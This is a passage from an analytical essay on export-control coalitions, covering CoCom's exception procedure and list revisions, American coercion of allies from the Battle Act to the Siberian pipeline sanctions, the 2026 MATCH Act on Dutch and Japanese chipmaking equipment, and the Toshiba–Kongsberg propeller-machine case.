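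A West German nuclear power plant may have been one of those sales. In 1973 a West German company settled the economic terms for building it at Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union, for $600 million. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975, saying that the Soviets had never agreed to international inspection. West Germany replied that the Soviet Union already had the technology. But it imported enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing that supply. In March 1976 it announced that the project would not go ahead. The official reason was a disagreement over supplying electricity to West Berlin, but many people suspected that the real reason was the American objections. German officials and businessmen disagreed about whether CoCom had given its final approval.

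Most of the American objections in 1977 concerned fairly small sales of advanced integrated circuits, electronic test equipment or computer accessories. Four concerned nickel powder. The larger cases included three proposals, all stopped by the American veto, to sell the means of making power transistors in the Soviet Union, radio link equipment in Hungary and integrated circuits in Romania. The United States argued that the transistor equipment would greatly expand Soviet production of reliable devices for military as well as civilian use. The three proposals are the closest cases in the 1977 record to the present dispute over chipmaking equipment.

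### Why the Americans asked so often and answered so slowly

The United States defended the strictest embargo and also asked for the most exceptions to it. Officials usually put its share of the requests at about half. It made 49 percent of the requests that CoCom approved in 1971–75, but 39 to 44 percent of all the requests considered each year from 1974 to 1977.

OTA thought computers were the likely reason. Computers were among the most frequent entries on the embargo list, and American firms were often the preferred or only supplier. Sales in the approved American cases came to $55 million in 1977, less than West Germany's $64 million.

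The American government was also much slower than the others to answer their requests. In the first half of 1977 it decided only 41 of 202 by the first discussion date, and another 31 within the two-week extension. GAO examined 76 requests that CoCom resolved later that year. Among those that needed no separate American licence and for which GAO could compare delays, the United States held up a decision for 36 days on average, while the slowest of the other members averaged less than one day. Requests that also needed an American re-export licence took 189 days to decide, compared with 57 for the rest.

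Some American officials did not know the deadlines existed. The delegates in Paris often could not tell other members why a case was late, so those members could not explain the delay to their exporters. In a State Department test, the delegation recommended answers in 27 cases before the full review in Washington, and the agencies reached the same answer in 25. The review therefore changed nothing in those 25 cases, although it may have mattered a good deal in the other two.

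The other governments were partly responsible for the delays. In five cases that the United States held for more than 90 days, American licensing officers said the original request had lacked necessary information, and the submitting governments took between 85 and 266 days to supply it. Some American officials also suspected that the allies were leaving the detailed review to them. An ally that did not want to refuse a sale itself could then blame Washington for the refusal.

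Many Europeans suspected that the United States delayed their requests for commercial reasons. A delay could cost a European firm its contract, while CoCom approved American requests almost automatically. French officials complained that a country without a product would block another's sale until it had the product too. By 1979, some CoCom members had begun to blame the delays on the American bureaucracy instead. A 1987 panel looked for evidence that the United States had used exceptions for unfair commercial advantage and found none, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The panel was American, though it had sought evidence on visits to Europe and Asia.

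The three allied countries that OTA studied most closely wanted different things from the procedure. West German officials supported CoCom but wanted it to be less cumbersome and its control list to allow for technical progress in Eastern Europe. American unpredictability bewildered them. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, then reversed the decision in April 1979. The contract eventually went to a French firm.

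The French disliked case-by-case review and would have preferred general guidelines that let each government judge for itself how to protect its security. One official said that when a country's real interests were at stake, "CoCom doesn't matter". Other members named France as the most frequent violator of the rules. The French denied this and said that others, especially Britain, got around the rules.

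Japan had less reason to complain, since only a small share of its trade was with communist countries. OTA thought the list was useful to Japan, which could cite it when refusing Chinese or Soviet requests for ships or machinery it did not want to sell. OTA expected Japanese suspicion of American motives to grow as Japan began to compete in large computers, and it found little or no Japanese support for tighter controls.

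### Sales that avoided a vote

A government that lost a vote could declare a "national interest" exception and make the sale anyway. A State Department official told OTA that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. CoCom refused 101 requests between 1974 and 1977 alone. Even if all the exceptions had fallen within those four years, governments would have formally defied fewer than one refusal in eight. This is a good record for a committee with no legal power, although governments might also have ignored refusals without declaring an exception.

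Far more often, a government kept a difficult case away from the committee. Sometimes it decided that it didn't need to submit the sale. At other times it preferred to settle the matter with other governments at the highest level, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. The refusal figures omit these cases, which were probably the ones whose outcomes governments cared about most.

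Members could also report some sales after making them. These covered spare parts, low-value goods, temporary exports for demonstrations and "administrative exceptions", which were listed items of lower performance. GAO put the administrative exceptions at about $100 million a year, half the value of the sales that CoCom approved case by case. Members were supposed to report them monthly, but since 1972 only the larger members had done so, and their reports were on average 18 months overdue. American officials gave the reports only a cursory look.

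Governments also read the same rules differently. The president's report acknowledged that list definitions were complex, suffered in translation and caused disputes over borderline cases. When the United States thought an ally had sold embargoed goods, it pressed for a common interpretation. Its view sometimes prevailed, but in other cases the members settled the dispute by relaxing the embargo, and the ally kept its sale.

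### Whether the lists kept growing

The number of exceptions depended on what was on the embargo list, which members revised in periodic reviews. Lind and Mastanduno argue that control regimes expand over time. OTA's estimates of the list's size support this for the first few years but not for the next two decades.

| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
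| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| September 1972 | 151 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

After the cuts that followed the Korean War, the list grew by about a third and then slowly shrank again. In 1976 it was little more than half its wartime length.

These counts are a poor measure of how much trade the list covered. GAO counted 105 industrial categories in 1979, before the members had finished their first review since 1976, so the drop from 149 must come largely from differences in what the sources counted. A single category could also be very broad. GAO described one item that accounted for about half of all export control cases, because its definition embargoed virtually everything of its kind and its notes then exempted some of it.

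A list can become stricter or looser without changing length. If the performance limit for computers stays the same while computers improve, the list covers more ordinary machines every year. The list was revised in April 1976, and new exception requests fell from a record 1,276 in 1975 to 926 in 1976. The number of items had barely changed since 1972, so the revision probably removed controls from many goods by rewriting their descriptions.

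Lind and Mastanduno's argument is better supported for the 1980s, which OTA's series does not cover. In the first half of the decade, CoCom added certain machine tools, dry docks, robotics, semiconductor manufacturing equipment, telecommunications switching equipment and software. It also removed lower-level computers after ten years of argument. Much of the growth that worries them was in the kinds of technology controlled, which a count of items would not show.

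The unanimity rule slowed both additions to CoCom's control list and removals from it. The United States could not add an item unless every other member agreed. In 1962 it took a proposed embargo on large steel pipe to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree to it in CoCom. Removing an item also required unanimity, so one government could keep a control that all the others thought pointless.

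Under a rule in place by the late 1970s, a proposal to remove an item from the control list succeeded if the item had been in commercial use in the West for five years and no other member made a counterproposal. But a member still had to make the proposal, and in the review that began in 1978, no government made an initial proposal on 23 of the 105 industrial categories. American specialists had recommended removing one item because it had limited uses and some communist countries could already make it. The State Department ran out of time to finish the paperwork, no other member proposed a change, and GAO expected the item to stay on the list. In that review, the United States recommended removing three categories and adding 16 new items.

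The 1987 National Academies panel thought that adding an item to the control list should require every member's consent, but removing one should not. It argued that if a single objection kept a control in place, the other governments would claim to support the control but enforce it badly. The panel also suggested that some items should drop off the list automatically unless members agreed again to keep them. Difficulty removing controls would be especially awkward for a coalition controlling AI chips, because a performance limit set for one year's best chips may soon cover ordinary ones.

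### How the procedure changed in the 1980s

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States stopped seeking exceptions for most sales to the Soviet Union and persuaded the other members to do the same. OTA's 1983 update to its study describes this "no exceptions" policy in the chapter *Implementation of the Export Administration Act of 1979*. The policy still allowed exceptions for public health and safety, and for sales that served Western security, such as servicing safeguards. President Carter did not apply it to Eastern Europe. U.S. approvals of high-technology exports to that region rose from $127 million in 1979 to $340 million in 1980, even though officials were checking more carefully for diversion to the Soviet Union.

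In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and further high-level meetings followed in 1983 and 1985. The members created a group of military advisers and began reviewing parts of the list continuously, instead of reviewing all of it every several years. These changes made the 1987 panel much more confident in CoCom than it would have been a few years earlier.

The members also began to vary their scrutiny of computers by data-processing rate. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* reported that a mainframe rated at 48 million or more needed the agreement of all 15 members. One rated between 28 and 48 million went through a 30-day review, in which members leaned towards approval if the buyer was suitable.

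By 1991 the industrial list had three levels of control. The members reviewed each sale of the most sensitive goods together, with a presumption against approval. They gave "favourable consideration" to sales of a middle group if the destination and use were appropriate. Each government decided for itself whether to allow sales of the least sensitive goods, which was called "national discretion". This system reduced the work, but it also made classification more important, since a government that put a product in the lowest group could approve its export without the other members' votes. The 1987 panel found that members often disagreed about where a product belonged and that CoCom had no computerised file of past decisions.

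### Two readings of a low refusal rate

CoCom may have refused so few requests because firms and governments had already dropped the hopeless ones. A firm whose application was rejected lost time, money and goodwill with its customer, and the 1987 panel reported that most firms tried to avoid rejection. Governments also refused some applications before they reached CoCom. In one example from the president's report, American officials refused a licence because the equipment was more powerful than its stated use required. The firm offered a weaker version and got its approval. If that sale later went to CoCom, it would have counted there simply as an approval.

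Careful screening is a plausible explanation for why no American requests were refused, since they had already passed the strictest national review of any member. But the allies may also have been reluctant to veto a sale by the country that held the committee together, and the lack of refusals is consistent with both explanations.

The less flattering explanation is that members let one another sell nearly anything. Lind and Mastanduno take roughly this view of the détente years, when they say exceptions "proliferated into the thousands annually". That is too high for the formal procedure. CoCom approved about 900 exceptions a year on average from 1971 to 1975, and the busiest year in OTA's figures, 1975, had 1,798 cases and 1,646 approvals. The total could have reached the thousands only if Lind and Mastanduno also counted sales that members reported afterwards.

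Their argument does not depend on the number, however. They cite the Nixon administration's approval of precision grinding machines for ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. A few such machines can matter more than hundreds of office computers. Approved exceptions came to less than 1 percent of the members' exports to the target countries, but this is only mildly reassuring, both for the same reason and because most of those exports were never under embargo.

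The refusal rate rose between 1974 and 1976, perhaps because the committee became stricter, or perhaps because the revised list no longer covered the easy cases and left the committee with harder ones. The rate measures how often governments still disagreed after each had decided what to submit, so it could be low under a strict embargo or a lax one.

The best place to look for an answer would be the national licensing files, which could show how many applications the French, West German and Japanese governments refused or discouraged before a case went to Paris. If those governments turned away a large share, screening would explain much of the low refusal rate. CoCom's own case files could show how often exporters had to supply weaker equipment or accept tighter conditions, and why governments withdrew requests. To find sales that bypassed the committee, a researcher would need to compare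 its approvals and the late reports of administrative exceptions with customs records and Soviet records of the Western equipment that arrived.

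## American pressure on allies, from the Battle Act to the MATCH Act

Although CoCom could not punish its members, the United States could. Over the years it threatened to withhold aid, claimed authority over American goods after they had left the country, and cut foreign firms off from American suppliers. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would use the last two methods to make the Netherlands and Japan tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment. Its supporters assume that pressure will make allies cooperate where voluntary agreement has not. The United States tried such pressure several times during the Cold War, with mixed results.

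### Aid and the Battle Act

In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with the East, imports and exports together, was only about $1.8 billion. OTA's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* takes these figures from work by the economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson.

| Year | Economic aid ($ billion) | Military aid ($ billion) | Western European trade with the East ($ billion) |
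|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | none listed | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 3.8 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1951 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1952 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1953 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1954 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1955 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In 1949 an ally stood to lose more money by giving up American aid than by giving up eastern trade, especially as the embargo covered only part of that trade. Total aid stayed larger than the trade until 1955, but the threat to withdraw it weakened earlier, because economic aid was worth less than the trade from 1952 and most aid was military from 1953. Cutting military aid would have weakened the armies whose advantage the embargo was meant to protect.

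Congress made the threat explicit in October 1951 with the Battle Act, named after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle. The act required the president to stop aid to any country that knowingly let embargoed goods go to the Soviet bloc. The cutoff was mandatory for arms and atomic materials, but for other strategic goods the president could continue the aid by determining that stopping it would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States".

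No president ever cut off aid under the Battle Act, partly because CoCom allowed exceptions to its controls. Once the United States had agreed to an ally's request for one, the president could cite it to Congress as grounds for continuing aid. This let the administration avoid a quarrel with the ally without openly ignoring the law.

The threat may still have had some effect. OTA could not tell whether the sanctions went unused because the act had limited trade or because officials wanted to avoid confrontations. The State Department also reported to Congress every year the destination, product and value of sales of goods that only the United States embargoed, and OTA thought this publicity might have deterred some of them. The reports would have embarrassed a government without it losing any aid, and the French, at least, had good reason to dislike publicity.

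Changes to the embargo list are better evidence of how much influence the aid gave Washington. In August 1954 the members cut the list by more than a third, although American aid that year still exceeded their trade with the East. If aid had let Washington dictate the list, it probably would not have accepted so large a cut, though President Eisenhower was more willing to relax the embargo than many of his officials. By 1979, OTA thought growing ties with the East had eliminated whatever leverage the United States once had, yet Europe and Japan still considered CoCom useful. Aid probably helped bring the allies into CoCom, but it cannot explain why they stayed for decades after it dwindled.

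### Permission to resell

Re-export controls put the pressure on companies, and the United States could apply them without CoCom's approval. A French firm that had bought an American computer under licence needed a second American licence to resell it in Hungary. If the computer was on the embargo list, the French government also had to ask CoCom for an exception.

American officials could therefore stop the same sale either by objecting in the committee or by refusing the re-export licence. They could also stop the resale of goods that only the United States controlled, over which CoCom had no authority.

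The rules also applied to some foreign products made with American parts or know-how. A French machine with enough American components could need an American licence. From 1959, some goods that foreign firms made directly from American technical data could need one too.

A French court was unlikely to punish a French firm for breaking American law, so Washington's practical means of enforcement was the denial order, which forbade anyone to supply American goods or technology to the firm it named. A manufacturer that depended on American parts could lose far more from a denial order than from cancelling one sale, while a firm that bought little from the United States could take the risk.

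This threat was easier to use than the Battle Act's because it would penalise one company without cutting the alliance's defence budget. It also irritated allied governments, partly because sales that needed the extra licence took so long to clear.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

The largest test of American pressure began outside CoCom. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline of roughly 4,500 kilometres from the Urengoy gas field in western Siberia to its western border, to supply Western Europe. European banks lent money for it, to be repaid from gas sales, and European firms sold pipe, turbines and compressors. Most of the equipment was not on CoCom's list.

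The Polish government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981, and President Reagan held Moscow responsible. On 29 December he announced sanctions that included a halt to American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. This already affected firms in Britain, West Germany and Italy, which were building turbines for the pipeline around rotors from the American company General Electric and could no longer get American permission to send those rotors on.

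On 18 June 1982, less than two weeks after a summit with the allies at Versailles, Reagan extended the sanctions to two groups of foreign companies. The first group was companies that Americans owned or controlled, such as Dresser France, a compressor maker that belonged to a Texas company. The sanctions covered their products even if these contained nothing American. The second group was independent firms that used American technology under licence, such as the French company Alsthom-Atlantique, which had the right to make General Electric's rotors and could have replaced the missing American ones. The new rules applied even to contracts that the firms had signed before the sanctions existed.

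The European governments told their companies to honour the contracts. In August Britain's trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used a 1980 law to forbid four firms in Britain to comply with the American order. The French government requisitioned Dresser France's services, so under French law the company could not refuse to deliver, and the compressors left for the Soviet Union. The European Community protested that the American rules violated international law. Continued American grain sales to the Soviet Union also weakened the American case.

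A Dutch court reached a similar view that September. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, had agreed to supply a French firm with 2,400 strings of geophones (seismic survey instruments) bound for the Soviet Union. Sensor said the American embargo prevented delivery. The court in The Hague held that international law did not give the United States authority to block the Dutch company's sale, and ordered Sensor to deliver.

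Washington answered with denial orders, first against Dresser France and the French engineering firm Creusot-Loire, then against companies in Italy, Britain and West Germany. Within days of the first orders, it narrowed them from all American goods to oil and gas equipment, which limited the damage to both sides but weakened the threat.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He said the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen CoCom's controls and to coordinate their lending to the Soviet Union. France denied being party to any such agreement. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline, and it was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

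The pressure failed in its immediate aim. CoCom did become stricter over the next few years, as supporters of coercion can point out, but the tightening had begun with the ministerial meeting of January 1982, five months before Reagan extended the sanctions to European firms. The sanctions probably did little more for CoCom than create a dispute that may have made the allies more willing to offer something there to end it.

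Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes such extraterritorial controls, and the alliance crises they caused, to American frustration with weak enforcement. That explanation fits the later sanctions on Toshiba better than the pipeline dispute, in which the Europeans had broken no CoCom rule. Reagan was asking them to join sanctions over events in Poland, which meant giving up gas and jobs they wanted. They might have resisted less if the demand had been to stop selling a machine with a clear military use.

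### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The foreign direct product rule descends from the 1959 rule on American technical data. It can require ASML to get an American licence for a lithography machine that it builds in the Netherlands, even though the machine has never been in the United States. For the rule to apply, the machine must be the direct product of American software or technology, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The buyer or destination must also be one that the rule covers.

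A separate test is based on a foreign product's American content. The usual threshold for exports to China is 25 percent of the product's value, and American export controls generally do not apply below it. The Commerce Department can lower the threshold to zero for particular equipment, so that a single controlled American part makes the equipment subject to the controls.

In 2020 the United States applied the product rule to chips that foreign manufacturers made for Huawei, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC could not run its plants without American equipment. The French government had ordered Dresser France to defy Washington, but Taiwan's government gave TSMC no such order.

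Washington has mostly held back from using the foreign direct product rule against the Netherlands and Japan. When the Commerce Department issued a version of the rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries, among others. The MATCH Act would set a date for ending that restraint.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), H.R. 8170, on 2 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), S. 4281, followed on 13 April, with Senator Pete Ricketts as lead sponsor.

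Both start from equipment that China cannot mass-produce to the standard of the world's leading supplier. Both include every deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machine, which prints finer patterns by putting liquid between the lens and the silicon wafer. They also cover certain tools for etching chips or depositing material on them, including those that make the vertical connections in stacked chips. American officials would review the list every year. Existing foreign-owned chip plants in China could keep receiving the equipment.

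Allied governments would have to refuse this equipment to all of China. For plants that make advanced chips and plants of companies such as Huawei, they would also have to refuse servicing and almost any item that American law can cover. The bills define servicing to include repairs, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting.

FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, rests much of its case on that last provision. The machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, so FDD Action expects that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. A ban on new sales alone would leave them running. The idea predates the bill. Lind and Mastanduno report that the second Trump administration raised the subject of maintenance restrictions with both governments in its first months.

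If the allies have not acted by the deadline, the bills require American officials to extend American controls to the allies' exports. Officials could do so by claiming jurisdiction over the finished machines. The bills would let American law reach foreign products that have any American content or that contain a chip presumed to come from American technology, software or equipment, as nearly all modern machines do.

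Officials could also restrict the use of American components. ASML gets the light sources for its deep ultraviolet machines from its subsidiary in San Diego, and Washington could allow their export only on condition that the finished machines do not go to China. A Dutch court would find this harder to block than the 1982 rules, because the control would apply before the parts left the United States.

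On 22 April, Baumgartner offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a milder version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee advanced the bill that day. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that China could not make advanced chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years.

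| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| What triggers American controls | Officials cannot certify that every ally has complied | Officials certify that a particular ally has not complied and diplomacy has failed | Officials cannot certify that every ally has complied |
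| Licence applications for equipment | Refuse | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Chinese companies named in the opening findings | 15 | 5 | None |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The most important difference between the House and Senate texts is what triggers the extension. Under the House texts it is close to automatic, because controls follow unless officials can vouch for every supplier country. Under the Senate text, officials would judge each country separately. Before imposing controls on Dutch exports, they would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with the Netherlands and that further delay would materially harm American security.

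The Senate bill requires officials to certify either that a country has complied or that talks have failed, but it sets no consequence for doing neither. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight might therefore make no certification. This leaves presidents some of the discretion that the Battle Act gave them. The House texts leave less, and Congress seems to have learned to make it harder for the executive to avoid acting.

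The Senate version treats each country separately, which would help Japan if it complied and the Netherlands did not. In that case, the original House bill, as written, would require American licences for all servicing of covered plants, including by Japanese firms, even though Japan had complied.

The deadlines are short by recent standards. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 came nine to eleven months after the American ones. The Senate bill allows about eight months, counting its 150 days and the full extension, and the House substitute allows about ten. The sponsors' announcement, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* (Senate Democrats), says the threat applies to allies that "cannot demonstrate progress" in 150 days. The bill is stricter, because an ally that shows progress gets only the extension and must have working controls to avoid the threat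 altogether.

Still, an ally would not have to copy American law. Controls with the "same practical effect" would be enough, so the Dutch could keep their case-by-case system if they refused the right licence applications. In June Baumgartner proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill. The amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) would also let officials send Congress their certifications in confidence. Confidentiality might suit a government willing to refuse licences but reluctant to announce a policy against China, as secrecy suited several CoCom members.

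### The allies object

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, and prime minister, Rob Jetten, promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, as IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma argues that the Netherlands, not American policymakers, should decide what Dutch companies export. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another.

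Allies also have a lot of money at stake. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Japanese equipment makers Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose business too.

The MATCH Act's progress was uncertain in early December 2026. The House had passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the final version (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the MATCH Act among those measures and describes Scott's approval as the last they needed.

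Yet on 8 December IO+ reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the bill too broad. He said it might be left out of the defence bill and delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, though he expected enough support for further chip restrictions. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill.

Negotiators had by then softened the terms on servicing. In Faisal's account, allies would still have 150 days, but companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. ASML might keep some business under that arrangement, but Sjoerdsma's objection would remain because Washington would still make the decision.

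### Did the threat already work?

Supporters of the bill reject the charge that coercion ruins cooperation. They argue that the earlier talks succeeded because of the threat of coercion, which the MATCH Act would only write into law. The Dutch and Japanese governments knew in 2023 that the United States could apply the foreign direct product rule if they refused. The former Biden official's account that the Dutch agreed under duress fits this argument.

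Events in 2023 and 2024 give the argument some support. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese plants by setting the threshold for American content at zero. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for both models, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch had their own security reasons for the change, but it also gave them back a decision the Americans had taken from them. American pressure may have led to a Dutch control without a crisis like that of 1982.

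However, a demand covering two machine models is smaller than a demand to ban all immersion equipment and end servicing. The earlier threat was also private and flexible. A public deadline would make it harder for a Dutch government to give way without appearing to take orders, and for Washington to accept a partial concession.

If Congress passes the bill, and the Netherlands and Japan adopt equivalent controls before the deadline and refuse licences in practice, the backers will have a strong case. Their case would be stronger still if the controls outlasted the American threat, which would expire after five years under the House texts. A repeat of 1982 would count against them, for instance if the Dutch government ordered ASML to fulfil its contracts or Washington narrowed its own rules to end the quarrel. The policy would also fail, though less visibly, if the two governments adopted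 the controls but then granted licences generously.

The governments might also refuse while their companies obey. That happened after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018. European Union law forbade European firms to comply, but most large firms left Iran anyway to protect their American business. ASML, which needs American components, could make the same choice. China would then lose the machines and the servicing, which is the main goal of the bill's sponsors, but Washington would have to police the sales of companies whose own governments opposed the rules.

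If the MATCH Act fails and the Dutch and Japanese still close the gap between their controls and American ones, with no serious threat in prospect, then consent was enough. If the gap stays open, the bill's backers will be right that persuasion alone falls short, but we still won't know whether their deadline would have done better.

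## The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

CoCom's members agreed on a control list in Paris, but each government had to enforce it at home. In the best-known test of that enforcement, which became public in 1987, a Japanese and a Norwegian company had lied to their own governments to get export licences and sold the Soviet Union machines for making ships' propellers. American officials believed the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter.

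### The sale

In autumn 1979 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, describes the deal that followed. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four MBP-110 machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. A larger trading house, C. Itoh, handled the export because Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of export control officials.

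The MBP-110 could move along nine axes at once, so it could cut complicated curves accurately. It needed a numerical controller, the computer that guides the cutting. The Soviet buyers wanted controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, which had recently won a large Soviet order. They also demanded better equipment from both firms than CoCom allowed. The rules permitted controllers that guided two axes at once, and exporters could apply to sell three-axis versions. Kongsberg signed its contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April 1981.

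Both companies then gave their licensing ministries false descriptions of the exports. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to improve an electric power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were the permitted two-axis version.

Neither ministry noticed, and customs officers in both countries relied on the exporter's papers and could not check the machines themselves. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) reports that MITI's inspectors never questioned the application. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licensing, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office.

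The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. Two were in place by December 1983, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), and the others followed in 1984. Staff from both companies travelled there to install them and train their operators. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine also arranged to sell four five-axis propeller machines, which it disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million. These were running by late 1984.

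Kongsberg's data division, which made the controllers, had almost never made a profit and faced closure. Bernard Green, who managed its sales to communist countries, said the division would have lost the order if it had followed the export rules. Wicken adds that Norwegian engineers had little respect for those rules, partly because they suspected the Americans of using them to favour American products. At Kongsberg, that suspicion may have made it easier to excuse breaking the rules.

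### Discovery and reform

The sale stayed secret until Wako Koeki dismissed its Moscow representative, Kumagai. He reportedly threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba Machine paid him, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials told Wrubel's sources that the Pentagon had pieced the story together from a series of clues, and both accounts could be true.

Japan took more than a year to admit the violation, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a formerly confidential article by a CIA officer who worked on the affair. The United States raised the allegation in 1986, and Japan denied it. That December, Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, raised it again with more detailed intelligence, but Japan relied on information from Toshiba and rejected his complaint. In January 1987, the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation,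 but Japan again denied involvement. Japan reopened the matter only in April, as American newspapers began to report the story and Congress took an interest.

Japan then acted quickly. Police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes on 30 April. In May MITI barred the company from trading with 14 Soviet bloc countries for a year and barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to them for three months. The chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned in July, although the corporation said its head office had known nothing of the sale. A Japanese court later convicted Toshiba Machine.

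The Norwegian government closed Kongsberg Trading, the subsidiary involved in the sale, and Kongsberg stopped supporting the equipment it had already delivered. Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime in Norway, so prosecutors could charge people only with giving the ministry false information. They had charged only Green when the two-year time limit for export offences expired in June 1987. They charged three people after a second round of investigation that autumn.

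Both governments also tightened their export controls, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). In September Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five, and the longest administrative ban from one year to three. It also planned to increase the number of MITI inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway announced a law with sentences of up to five years, a ten-year time limit, and controls on services and technology as well as goods.

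At a special CoCom meeting in July 1987, the members agreed to cooperate more closely on licensing and enforcement, but they created no new powers to inspect or punish. Japan and Norway made firmer changes in their national laws, having found that they could barely prosecute the kind of violation they had promised to prevent.

### What the Norwegian police found

In October 1987 the Norwegian police published a report on Kongsberg's wider trade with the Soviet Union. They had examined 141 controllers sold since 1974 and found that 112 had been exported in breach of CoCom's rules. Most had gone to Swedish, French, Italian, West German and Japanese machine tool makers, which attached them to their own products and exported them again.

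The report also contained information suggesting that American companies had broken the rules, and the Norwegians passed this information to Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* described about 140 devices sold over ten years as having helped the Soviets make silent propellers. That description is too broad, because a factory at Volgodonsk that made power plant equipment ordered 58 of these controllers. Wicken's breakdown also shows that the violations differed greatly in seriousness.

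| Controllers | Number | Position under CoCom's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Early programmable models | 32 | Rules unclear at the time; police did not blame Kongsberg |
| Two-axis | 29 | Allowed |
| Three-axis | 55 | Needed permission, which Western governments commonly gave |
| Four-axis | 7 | Too advanced on paper; witnesses said the buyer could use only three axes |
| Programmable models for Volgodonsk | 3 | Clear breach |
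| Five-axis and nine-axis | 14 | Clear breach |

These categories add up to 140, one fewer than the police total. The 112 violations are the 141 controllers minus the 29 two-axis ones, so they include the early sales for which the police did not blame Kongsberg, and many others that would probably have received a licence if anyone had applied. Seventeen controllers clearly gave the Soviet Union more than CoCom would have accepted.

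The early sales reflect a different kind of failure, a disagreement among CoCom members over the embargo's scope. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg supplied controllers for five-axis machines made by the French firm Ratier-Forest, later called Forest Line. The machines cut propellers, propeller models and turbine blades, and some of the controllers went to the Baltic shipyard. The French government never submitted the sales to CoCom. At a 1976 meeting, it was explained that France did not share the American and British view that the embargo covered the whole package.

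The French government had read the rules in its exporter's favour, so no company had to deceive a ministry for those sales to go ahead. Norway was also lax, and kept sending controllers to France without CoCom import certificates even after the 1976 meeting had settled that it needed them. The later sales were more clearly fraudulent. In the early 1980s Kongsberg gave its ministry false information about ten more five-axis controllers for Forest Line machines.

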